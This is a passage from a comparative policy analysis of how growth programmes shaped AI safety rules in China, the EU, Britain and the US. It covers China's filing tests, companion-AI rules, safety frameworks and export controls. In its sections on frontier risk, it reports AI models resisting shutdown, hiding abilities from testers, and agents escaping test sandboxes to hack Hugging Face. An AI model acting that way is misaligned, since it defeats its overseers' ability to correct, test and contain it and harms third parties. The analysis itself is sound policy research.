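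Chinese regulators began taking filings in 2023 without waiting for the standard, unlike the EU, which waited for standards on its high-risk rules. From February 2024, a simpler technical document served as a guide.

### What the tests look for

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first has eight, including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. The second has nine kinds of discrimination. The standard asks for at least 50 questions on each of these 17 risks but only 20 on each of the other 14, which cover commercial wrongs, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers. The required minimum is therefore

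17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 850 + 280 = 1,130

questions, of which three-quarters concern the first two groups. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

The 31 risks do not include help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or a model that evades its developer's control. Some dangerous answers would count under broad headings such as content prohibited by other laws, and developers must also check their models for hidden backdoors. But a company could meet the minimum without asking its model any questions about pathogens. There is also no general pass rate for ordinary factual errors, which count mainly in sensitive services such as medical or financial information.

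This focus follows from the regulator's job of supervising online information, and public concern reinforced it. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's rules on synthetic content to face-swap videos that caught the public's attention, after which officials spent 2017 to 2020 working out a response.

An August 2026 commentary in Caixin Global is more favourable, rating China's tools as effective against malicious use and technical failures but weaker on wider harms such as lost jobs. The rating for malicious use is plausible for fraud and fake videos, where labels and content checks help. It is less convincing for hacking, because someone seeking help with an attack wants a working program and does not intend to publish anything.

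### Tight control or help for industry

Several facts suggest that the filing system controls AI services tightly. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes Chinese AI firms as effectively subordinated to the state's aims. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports that local regulators have acted against services that had not filed. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported that Apple's AI features won approval in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as the expected partners. The first of those features reached American users in October 2024, although trade tensions and the search for partners may explain part of the delay.

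Other evidence suggests that local governments treat filing as a service to business. The city of Beijing gives companies one-on-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which reports 216 filed models there in February. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the city's 30% share of the national total as an achievement.

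The two views are compatible, because helping a company prepare does not lower the required pass rate. The help would weaken the control if local offices approved models that other offices would reject. Outsiders cannot check whether this happens, because the CAC publishes the services that complete the process but not those that fail or give up. The rise in filings could reflect easier reviews or more applicants.

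The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, since a city that counts filings as a success also runs the office that handles them. The risk is smaller for new models, which the national CAC also has to accept, than for apps, which the local office registers alone. But a city gains nothing from a chatbot that embarrasses the Party, so local officials have a strong reason to check for political problems and a weaker reason to check for other risks.

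### Labels and companions

Later rules added to the duties in the 2023 measures. Since September 2025, a rule issued by four agencies, including the CAC and the police ministry, has required AI-generated content to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所, records that the CAC cracked down in February 2026 on false content being spread without labels. A screenshot removes the hidden label, so the rule works better against careless users than against determined ones.

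The rules on human-like AI companions were also loosened before adoption, as the 2023 measures were. The CAC published the draft alone in December 2025. That draft, 国家网信办's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered any service that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally with users. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies, again including the planning and industry agencies, issued a narrower version. It covers only sustained emotional interaction and excludes customer service, work assistants, education and research, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

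The final rules are stricter for children than the draft, which would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. The final version bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users of any age how long they have been chatting. They must also step in when someone talks of suicide. The rules thus restore for companion services the protection of adults from dependence that the CAC had dropped from its 2023 draft.

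A provider must assess its service before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for a large company, so the power to shut a service down is a much greater threat.

Companies reacted before the rules took effect on 15 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing user-created characters from their chatbots. Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao also suspended its agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was a companion service.

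These rules work against a growth goal. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) points out that in 2025 the government's AI Plus programme, which promotes AI across the economy, had called for faster development of companion apps. According to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), the companion rules themselves encourage providers to expand into child care and company for the elderly. The growth goal may have helped to narrow the definition, but regulators still restricted a popular product. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 would also consider users' mental condition, because the special protections now depend mainly on age.

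### Research and use inside companies

The 2023 measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company could train a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and let its own engineers use it for a year without having to assess or file it. If the company later offered the model to the public, the review would cover the training data and the model's answers, but not what the model had done inside the company.

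If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the measures would not help, though laws on hacking and network security would still apply. Ethics review rules issued by ten government departments in spring 2026 may also fill part of the gap. Organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks must set up a review committee, and outside experts must examine high-risk work, such as systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake. These rules cover research as well as products, but a company's own committee does the first review, and an internal coding agent may not count as high-risk.

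Growth policy is a plausible cause of the exemption, which became explicit when the articles promoting AI and the signatures of the science and education ministries appeared. But the purpose of the measures explains it at least as well. A model the public cannot use cannot sway public opinion, so an internet regulator had little reason to cover it. The companion rules have the same limit, and Latham & Watkins thinks internal use and research probably fall outside them too.

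The gap existed from the start, but drift has widened it. In 2023, models used inside companies mostly drafted text for employees to read. By 2026, agents could run programs and change files by themselves, but the exemption for internal use had not changed.

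## China: frontier risk inside the AI Plus programme

China's filing system tests what a chatbot tells the public, not whether a frontier model could break into a power company's network or get around its developer's controls. Chinese officials have described such dangers in increasingly strong terms since 2024, while the government has pushed to put AI into almost every part of the economy by 2030.

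### The AI Plus targets

CERRE considers Chinese AI policy consistent since a 2017 development plan, with the emphasis now moving from building AI to spreading its use. The main instrument for this is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, launched in August 2025. The founding document, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. Its main target is a "penetration rate" for AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

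The cabinet did not define that rate, so officials have some freedom to report success. The rate could mean the share of companies that have tried an agent or the share of households that own a smart device, and 90% on either measure would be much easier to reach than 90% of all office work.

The last of the document's 14 numbered sections covers safety. It calls for action on opaque models, invented facts and biased algorithms, and for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies, but sets no figures or deadlines. The section before it promises more public funding and government purchasing for AI, and does not make either conditional on safety tests.

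The State Council tells every province and ministry to carry out the programme in its own way, with the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, coordinating. It does not say how it will judge local officials. Chinese ministries and provinces usually turn a national goal into targets of their own, and some already have. The manufacturing plan, which CSET translates as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 model companies, but its aim for safety is only to improve governance.

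Researchers disagree about whether hitting such targets helps an official's career. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders with faster economic growth were more likely to be promoted. Victor Shih and colleagues found in 2012 that growth did not help officials rise within the Communist Party's top ranks. A serious industrial accident can block an official's promotion however well the local economy has done, but the AI Plus document includes no such veto.

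The programme is also part of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature approved in March 2026. In its recommendations for the plan, the Party leadership called for taking the lead in AI applications and, in the next sentence, for better AI laws and ethical rules. Planning officials said in November that they would deepen AI Plus over the five years, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

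### What comes first in "development and security"

Chinese officials' set phrase on growth and safety is that the country must coordinate development and security. The word 安全 means both safety and security, so the phrase covers a chatbot's bad medical advice as well as a foreign cyberattack. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, focused on foreign threats, writing that American models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

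The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the clearest ranking of development and security. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the CAC, the internet regulator. The framework gives the two goals equal weight, but in the same sentence it makes innovation the "first priority" and preventing risk the starting point and final aim.

Two goals can't have equal weight if one of them comes first. The phrases make more sense if safety is a limit within which officials promote AI as fast as they can. An aviation ministry can want more flights and still ground every aircraft with a cracked wing, because engineers agree on which cracks are dangerous. The framework proposes grading AI risks by use, scale and level of intelligence, but no Chinese law specifies which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release.

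In People's Daily's *Global AI Governance* (2026), Li Yan, of a government-linked Chinese research institute, called balancing development and security a central difficulty and said that preparations for advanced AI still lacked widely accepted global standards.

### Three versions of a safety framework

The committee has published its framework every September since 2024, and each version treats loss of control as a more immediate danger.

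| Version | Released | What it adds on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | Intelligence might make a sudden leap first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | Some models have reportedly resisted being shut down, hidden abilities from testers and broken out of tests to enter real systems |

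The descriptions of the first two versions come from The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the third, the committee also warns that AI shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and adds a separate scheme for managing agent risks. The committee bases its account of misbehaving models on industry reports, not its own tests.

The framework is not binding, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) presents it as a way to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. It still has some influence because it indicates which standards the committee may write next. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe version 2.0 as a standards roadmap that shows growing concern about loss of control and the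 abuse of open-source models. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC also uses the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

China can turn advice into a national standard, as it did with the guide to the filing tests, but those tests do not yet cover the hacking and loss-of-control risks that the framework warns about.

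In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which The Straits Times describes as more specific. Developers are supposed to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The newspaper's report mentions no penalties.

Besides accidents and misuse, the framework covers supply-chain risks. In version 3.0, these include "individual countries" using export controls to cut off chips and software. Chinese companies could therefore make AI safer in the official sense by buying more domestic chips, although this would not make a model easier to control.

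### An article in one law and a promise of another

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026. Under a new article, the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, improves ethical rules, strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision, and promotes the use of AI. These duties all fall on the state, so no company can break them, but the article gives agencies a statutory basis for later rules. In March, the legislature's report described the amendment as a measure on data security and personal information, according to CGTN (2026).

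A general AI law has been on and off the agenda for longer. The State Council listed a draft for submission to the legislature in its plans for 2023 and 2024. In 2025 it dropped the draft and mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI, a phrase it repeated in the AI Plus document that August. Delegates to the legislature kept proposing an AI law, but Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* counts it among the proposals on which that year's committee reports added nothing meaningful.

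A comprehensive AI law became a government aim again in 2026. In May the cabinet promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, whereas it committed to sending the legislature a draft on road traffic (MLex, *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*, 2026). In July a spokesman for the planning agency also promised to speed up the AI law and said China wanted AI to develop both fast and steadily (TMTPost, 2026).

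On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official of the same agency, repeated the promise. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports Wang as saying that a basic, comprehensive law would form the framework of the legal system for AI. Other laws would secure the supply of data, computing power and algorithms, and safety standards would cover the whole life of an AI system. Wang gave no date, and Caixin noted that China still had no national law on AI.

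The government has not explained why it dropped the draft in 2025. Growth policy is a plausible reason, since the new wording stressed development and AI Plus followed three months later. The filing system may also have made a difficult law less urgent, because it already gave regulators control over the services that worried them most. The promise of a law returned in May 2026, which suggests that growth policy had not ruled one out for good. The agents' escapes that summer came too late to explain the May promise, but they may explain why officials repeated it.

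The planning agency that coordinates AI Plus is also promising the safety standards. It was among the agencies that joined the CAC in issuing the 2023 measures, which were looser than the CAC's draft. The AI law could therefore be loosened in a similar way, but no comparison is possible until a draft appears.

### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* (求是), the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI signed Qing Yuan (青原). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warns that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. A shorter version on the journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later.

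Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The post notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

The rest of the essay supports that caution. The warning takes up one sentence in a long text, most of which is about the gap between rich and poor countries, rivalry between great powers and the slowness of international talks. Qing Yuan wants both "uncrossable" safety red lines and room for industry to experiment, but does not say what the red lines are. The essay recommends that countries start working together on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and climate warnings, but makes no specific recommendations for Chinese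 developers.

Earlier official commentary had treated loss of control as mainly an American failing. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, 钟言 (2026) wrote on the journal's website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, that the incident showed the danger of Washington's market-led approach. 钟言 also called loss of control a real risk but said that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bypassed a testing sandbox at the British AI Security Institute.

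Some leaders of Chinese laboratories want the self-improvement that the essay warns about. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) hopes its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

### What binds a frontier developer today

If a Chinese company trained a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than most professionals, the 2023 measures would exempt its use inside the company, and the filing tests for a public chatbot would not have to cover hacking. If the company published the model's weights, the measures might not apply at all, because they regulate services and a file of weights is not clearly a service.

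Ordinary law and the new ethics rules may apply to the company, but no Chinese rule specifically requires it to measure the harm the model could do to other people's computers, report the result to the government or hold back a dangerous model. If the company supplied the model in the EU and used more than 10^25 operations to train it, the AI Act would normally require it to assess those risks.

Even without a written duty, the government has many informal ways to influence Chinese firms, and a phone call could probably stop a launch. But officials can only stop a danger that someone has noticed, and without a duty to test or report, they depend on what the developer volunteers.

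China had no binding rule on dangerous capabilities for AI Plus to weaken, so this gap existed from the start. Growth policy may have helped keep it open, most plausibly through the delay to the AI law. The evidence for that is weaker than for the American testing order, where officials shortened a draft after objections that are on record.

### Who tests Chinese models

Some Chinese laboratories test for dangerous capabilities. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones for risks such as hacking, deception and self-replication. No model reached red, but the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers can run these tests, but it does not show that companies must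 pass them before releasing a model.

There is less evidence from companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments that included testing their models by trying to make them misbehave. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability. The company had not published the results. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors and also provide for outside researchers to test open models.

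Companies and commentators do publicise a model's hacking ability when it is an achievement. *从技术变革到全球治理* (周力, 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on one part of CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. In China the score was treated as evidence that domestic companies were catching up, whereas in the United States a high score on the government's own classified benchmark would make a model eligible for early review.

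Chinese state bodies publish less than their British and American counterparts. China's closest equivalent to the British institute is a network of existing institutions formed in 2025, and Geopolitechs expects a new Chinese-led international organisation to replace it as the country's main channel for international work on AI safety. The best-known findings on how well Chinese models can escape containment, and how secure they are, come from the British institute and the US testing centre. The Chinese government may test models in secret, as the US government does, but official speeches are not evidence that it does.

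According to Sina Finance (2026), Wang said in November that a Chinese model, which he did not name, had recently helped to deal with an international security incident. This matches Hugging Face's statement that it used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after more restricted American models had proved less useful. The incident shows that an open Chinese model can help defenders, but not that anyone tested the model for danger before its release.

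### The proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the stated aims include preventing misuse and that most AI technology would remain free to export. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

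The draft would cover installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but not letting the same customer use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A criminal overseas could still ask a Chinese model about hacking. The American export letter of June 2026, by contrast, cut off foreign users who never received the model itself. The Chinese draft is therefore better suited to keeping technology from rivals than to preventing misuse, though a licence requirement could stop a dangerous model from being sold to someone likely to misuse it.

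Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licences. The exemption makes sense regardless of growth policy, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The simplified licences are harder to justify on safety grounds. The committee acknowledges in its 2026 framework that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy. A check would therefore be most useful before the weights are first published.

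The easier terms fit AI Plus, in which the State Council calls for open-source projects with international influence and tells universities to consider giving students course credit for contributions. Open models are also a commercial strategy for Chinese developers, who have trouble buying the best chips and can win foreign users by giving their models away. Both reasons probably influenced the draft. Its first public version already included the easier terms, so there is no stricter text to compare it with.

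The controls could still become a safety provision. If the simplified licence covers the first publication of a new model's weights, Chinese officials would have their first formal chance to ask what an open frontier model can do before anyone can download it. Whether they ask will depend on the final list and on whether the ministry has staff who can evaluate the answer.

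## What the cases share and where they differ

All four governments run growth programmes alongside their safety provisions, but the provisions have fared very differently. The table below compares the seven AI cases and rates the evidence that growth policy caused the weakness in each. The evidence is strong where someone objected on the record on growth grounds and the text then changed to match. It is moderate where growth policy fits the timing and content but another explanation also fits, and weak where there is little evidence beyond a motive. "Conflict in drafting" means that officials or legislators loosened a provision to promote growth before adopting it.

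| Case | What governments added to what | Finding | Evidence that growth policy was a cause | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk AI | A growth programme and the Omnibus, on top of the AI Act | Conflict: later start, softer literacy duty, more exempt old systems | Moderate for the delay, strong for the literacy duty | Standards and national authorities were not ready |
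| EU: general-purpose models | Duties for developers, added late to a bill about uses of AI | Conflict in drafting; gap for unreleased models; drift in the computing threshold | Strong for the drafting, moderate for the gap | EU product law normally starts when a product reaches the market |
| UK: testing institute | A voluntary testing body on top of sector regulators, then growth zones beside both | Gap: no duty on frontier developers | Moderate | American pressure |
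| US: state laws | Federal orders and lawsuits against state safety laws | Conflict, mostly attempted; gap in incident reporting | Weak for the federal campaign, moderate for growth worries inside the states | In Colorado, doubts about the act that were older than the federal campaign |
| US: voluntary testing | A testing order on top of a deregulatory programme | Conflict in drafting, then hardening through export law; gaps for biology, loss of control and internal use | Strong for the shorter review, moderate for the gaps | The change of government in 2025 |
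| China: public AI services | Articles promoting AI, added to an internet regulator's draft | Conflict in drafting; gap for in-house use, which drift widened | Moderate | No developer could have met the draft's accuracy rule |
| China: frontier risk | Advisory safety frameworks beside AI Plus | Gap from the start | Weak | The filing system already covered the services that worried regulators most |

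### How growth policy did its damage

Safety provisions were weakened mainly when legislators or officials changed the provisions themselves, for example by postponing a start date or shortening a test. Subsidies, planning privileges and adoption targets did little direct harm to them. The EU's gigafactories, Britain's AI Growth Zones and China's AI Plus targets carry almost no safety conditions, but nobody has shown that any of them reduced a safety provision's reach, staff or budget.

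Nobody has traced a smaller fine or a dropped case to Britain's growth duty either, though regulators rarely publish their reasons for not opening a case.

Most of the changes came before the provisions took effect. Officials and legislators narrowed the EU's duties for general-purpose models, the Chinese review and the American testing order while these were still drafts. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, and Colorado replaced its act, after adoption but before the start date. A rule that has not taken effect has no beneficiaries yet to defend it. Two provisions, the EU's literacy duty and Biden's reporting order, lost force after taking effect.

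### Whether other causes explain more

Unready standards are the best rival explanation for the EU's postponement, but they explain only part of it. In July 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that the same deregulation drive was weakening the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018 and was not waiting for any standard.

Lack of readiness explains little in the other cases. Chinese regulators and the EU's AI Office both started with stopgaps instead of waiting for standards, so readiness seems to be partly a choice.

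Foreign pressure matters most in Britain. It played a smaller part in the EU, and nothing suggests that it loosened the Chinese rules. Even in Britain, its effect is hard to separate from that of growth policy, because ministers were counting on American investment.

A change of government partly explains one case, the revocation of Biden's order. In the other cases, the provision weakened while the leader or ruling party stayed the same.

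Growth policy is the only one of the four explanations that plays some part in every case. This is partly because every case chosen comes from a government with a growth programme. Since growth policy is present in all of them, it cannot explain why some provisions gave way and others held.

The table also cannot be used to estimate how often growth policy weakens safety provisions. It records some kind of conflict in five of the seven cases, but even if those seven had been drawn at random from all countries, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 29% to 96%. The cases actually come from the largest AI powers and from Britain, which has an unusually prominent testing institute. Cases from the same government also share leaders and events, so they are not independent.

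### The same gap in four places

In all four jurisdictions, most safety duties do not apply to a powerful model that its developer has not released. Each government may have wanted to spare its laboratories these duties, or lawmakers may have followed their habit of regulating what reaches customers or the public. Either explanation would account for the gap, so its presence in all four jurisdictions does not favour one over the other.

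California is a more informative case because its legislature also wanted AI growth, yet SB 53 covers internal use, as Biden's order did. A government can therefore pursue growth and still address internal use. Growth goals may still affect how much it requires, since the regular summaries under SB 53 are a small burden on developers.

### Why some provisions held or hardened

A legal basis is the most obvious source of strength for a safety provision. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and China's pre-release review are binding, and both survived alongside ambitious growth programmes. In Britain, where testing has no legal basis, Anthropic could bypass the institute in September 2026 without breaking any rule.

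A statute binds companies, but the legislature that passed it can change it, as happened with the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's act. Britain's voluntary institute kept its funding, and its tests became more ambitious. Already being in force seems to protect a rule better than being written into statute. The general-purpose duties, the Chinese review and SB 53 were all in force when they came under pressure from growth policy. The literacy duty is evidence against this, because the EU softened it after it had applied for 17 months. That duty fell on nearly every company that sells or uses AI, whereas the rules that survived bind far fewer.

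Sponsorship by a security agency also seems to help. The British institute kept its funding after ministers renamed it and shifted its focus towards security. Trump, who wants to override state AI laws, signed an order that lets the NSA's director decide which models qualify for review. Governments can present such testing as protection against foreign hackers, which fits a growth programme more easily than a duty to check hiring software for bias.

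The EU's duties for general-purpose AI count against this explanation, because they stayed in place under the AI Office, which is not a security agency. China's cybersecurity standards committee also counts against it, because the committee has warned about loss of control every year since 2024, but its framework is still not binding. Security sponsors also tend to narrow what they protect, as when the British institute dropped bias and the American benchmark left out biology.

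The third possible source of strength is a visible incident. Grok's sexualised images led to the EU's ban on nudifier apps, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos led to the American testing order, although Mythos was a warning and not an accident. The main counterexample is the attack on Hugging Face, which was probably the best-known AI incident of 2026. Five months later, none of the four jurisdictions had adopted a binding duty in response.

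Five months is a short time, though. The EU took about six months to respond to the Grok scandal with a ban, and it managed that only because the Omnibus was already before Parliament. American officials reacted to Fable 5 within three days by using existing export law. British ministers are adding AI to a cybersecurity bill already in progress. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the White House had no bill or power it was willing to use, and it settled for promises from the companies.

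An incident therefore seems to harden a rule quickly when officials already have a legal tool they can use. This pattern comes from the seven cases, so they cannot also test it. California could provide a test, since OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen SB 53. If the pattern holds, California will probably amend the law soon, mainly to address break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

### What counts of national strategies add

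Studies that cover many countries can show how common it is to mix growth and safety goals, because they aren't limited to seven cases. Most of them use text-coding, in which researchers read official strategies and record the goals and instruments each one mentions.

*Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) coded the AI strategies of 22 countries and the EU as they stood at the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. It left out Britain because Britain had not yet published a general strategy. Of the 1,829 policy measures it identified, 400 (21.9%) referred to responsible development in some way.

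About half of the instruments counted were financial, such as public investment in research. Only 158, or about one in twelve, were laws or other hard rules. Fewer still regulate safety, because the 158 include sandboxes and immigration rules to attract skilled workers.

Djeffal and his co-authors also scored how closely each strategy matched four types of state, on a scale from 0 to 1. China scored 0.71 as an "entrepreneurial" state, which drives innovation itself, and 0.75 as a regulatory one. Ten strategies combined these two types. The strategies differed mainly in how active the government was, rather than in whether it promoted or regulated AI. The share of measures that mentioned responsibility was largely unrelated to the type of state. A mixture of growth and safety goals was therefore normal from the start, which is another reason not to treat such a mixture as a sign of trouble.

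The study also suggests that strategies may be a poor guide to later regulation. The EU scored only 0.51 as a regulatory state, a value that Djeffal and colleagues call unstable, yet the Commission proposed the AI Act less than four months after their data ended.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) examines whether governments connect their goals to instruments. Two coders scored each possible link from 0 to 3, giving a 1 if the goal and instrument merely appeared in the same document and a 3 if the text explained how one served the other. The study reports that 85% of strategies explicitly linked economic competitiveness to research funding, while 68% linked ethical AI to regulation. The most common mismatch was an ethical goal with no instrument, or only a vague one, to carry it out.

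This difference fits the cases, but the numbers are unreliable. The paper gives its sample as "15–20" strategies and lists 20, none from after 2021. Of 20 strategies, 85% is 17 but 68% is 13.6, so the two percentages must have different bases or one of them is wrong.

Azin and Zandhessami place the UK among the four countries with the most coherent strategies, along with Finland, Canada and Germany. The British documents they used date from 2018 and 2021. Their score measures how well connected the documents are, so it could not have shown that Britain still had no binding duty on frontier developers in December 2026.

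In the largest study, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and found 95 with a national AI strategy. They excluded strategies that were not public or not in English and counted updated versions separately, which left 74 national strategies, plus regional ones from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They recorded whether each strategy included a given goal, approach or principle.

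| What the strategy includes | National strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| A focus on laws and regulation | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Of the 74 strategies, 68 endorse ethical AI and at most 29 focus on laws and regulation, so at least 39, more than half, endorse ethical AI without that focus. Faveri and Bhasin call the risk "ethics washing", meaning ethical language with no commitment behind it. But some governments may cover regulation in digital strategies or single-sector plans, which the study excluded. The researchers acknowledge that these exclusions probably lead it to undercount security. They also leave the coding of AI safety frameworks to future work, so a commitment to ethical AI in their data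 is not the same as a safety provision.

The researchers also counted each goal by year to see whether strategies are becoming more alike. Eighteen of the strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017, so a rising count may just mean that more governments published strategies in 2019. Percentages would not have helped much, since each 2017 strategy would be a third of that year's total.

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, compare how the EU and the United States regulate. In their account, the EU tries to anticipate risks with one comprehensive set of rules, while the United States responds to specific risks as they appear, often sector by sector or state by state. They conclude that the American approach is stricter in practice because it is easier to enforce, and that it leaves more room to learn from experience. Their earlier conference abstract, *A Question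 of (Regulatory) Style?*, lists possible reasons for the difference, including interest groups, attitudes to risk and federalism.

The cases support part of this conclusion. American officials forced a model off the market within days, while the EU's high-risk duties still do not apply. But the officials used export law, and probably misused it, so the speed did not come from a better AI rule. State law looks less enforceable than the conclusion suggests, since Colorado dropped its main duties before they applied and the Hugging Face attack fell below California's reporting threshold.

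Others think the EU and US systems are closer than they look. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in September 2026 that Europe regulates in advance while America often reaches similar results through court cases, according to The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. Virkkunen has an interest in saying so, because she oversees rules that Washington dislikes. *How Wide is the Atlantic?*, a conference summary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, also finds less divergence than people usually assume, but adds that officials in Brussels and Berlin are more comfortable regulating to protect established industries. On that view, a growth motive can produce more rules as well as fewer.

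### What text-coding misses

Coding policy texts is a good way to identify the goals governments want to be seen to have and the commitments they leave out, but it is much less informative about enforcement. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, concludes that policy texts reveal intentions more reliably than implementation or social outcomes.

Text-coding cannot detect drift, because drift leaves the text unchanged. A researcher who coded the AI Act in 2024 and again in 2026 would find the same computing threshold both times and miss how far it had drifted. Conversion is almost as hard to find, because no collection of AI strategies would include the American export rules used to switch off Fable 5 or the private letters that applied them.

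Coders can also take a government's description of its own policy at face value. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union says it is giving companies more help "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, but the same law postponed the main high-risk duties. A coder who recorded only the stated goals would find no conflict.

Reading laws instead of strategies helps somewhat. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classifies five early AI laws and proposals by features such as their enforcement mechanisms, whether they act before or after harm occurs, and how much say the public has. But the enforcement mechanisms in a law or proposal may never be used. Of the five measures, Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and a Canadian bill had lapsed in Parliament.

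To learn whether a safety provision works, researchers need records such as the number of inspectors, the models developers withheld from testers and the cases regulators closed. No strategy contains these records, and governments publish few of them.

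## What a coherent design would require

Few records show which safety provisions work, so the best guide to designing one is how earlier provisions failed. The seven AI cases suggest seven requirements, each of which addresses a failure that has already happened. Meeting each one means giving up some speed, money or political support. A government can adopt them one at a time, as patches to its existing policy mix.

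### A rule for when goals collide

Chinese officials give growth and safety equal weight but put innovation first. British regulators must consider growth but have no duty to consider the government's AI principles. In both countries, an official can defend either keeping a launch date or delaying it for another week of testing.

American aviation law is clearer about priorities. In the U.S. Code's *Policy* (2011), Congress lists aims for the transportation secretary, starting with "assigning and maintaining safety as the highest priority in air commerce". Nobody applies this literally, because that would mean grounding every flight. In practice, regulators set minimum safety standards, and airlines that meet them compete on price and routes.

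An AI law could work the same way. If it guaranteed testers at least 30 days with a new model, officials could consider growth when deciding whether to ask for 60 days, but not as a reason to allow fewer than 30. However, a fixed minimum will sometimes delay a harmless model, and officials could not make an exception. Legislators would also have to agree on a number, which is harder than agreeing that safety matters.

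### Start dates that hold and thresholds that move

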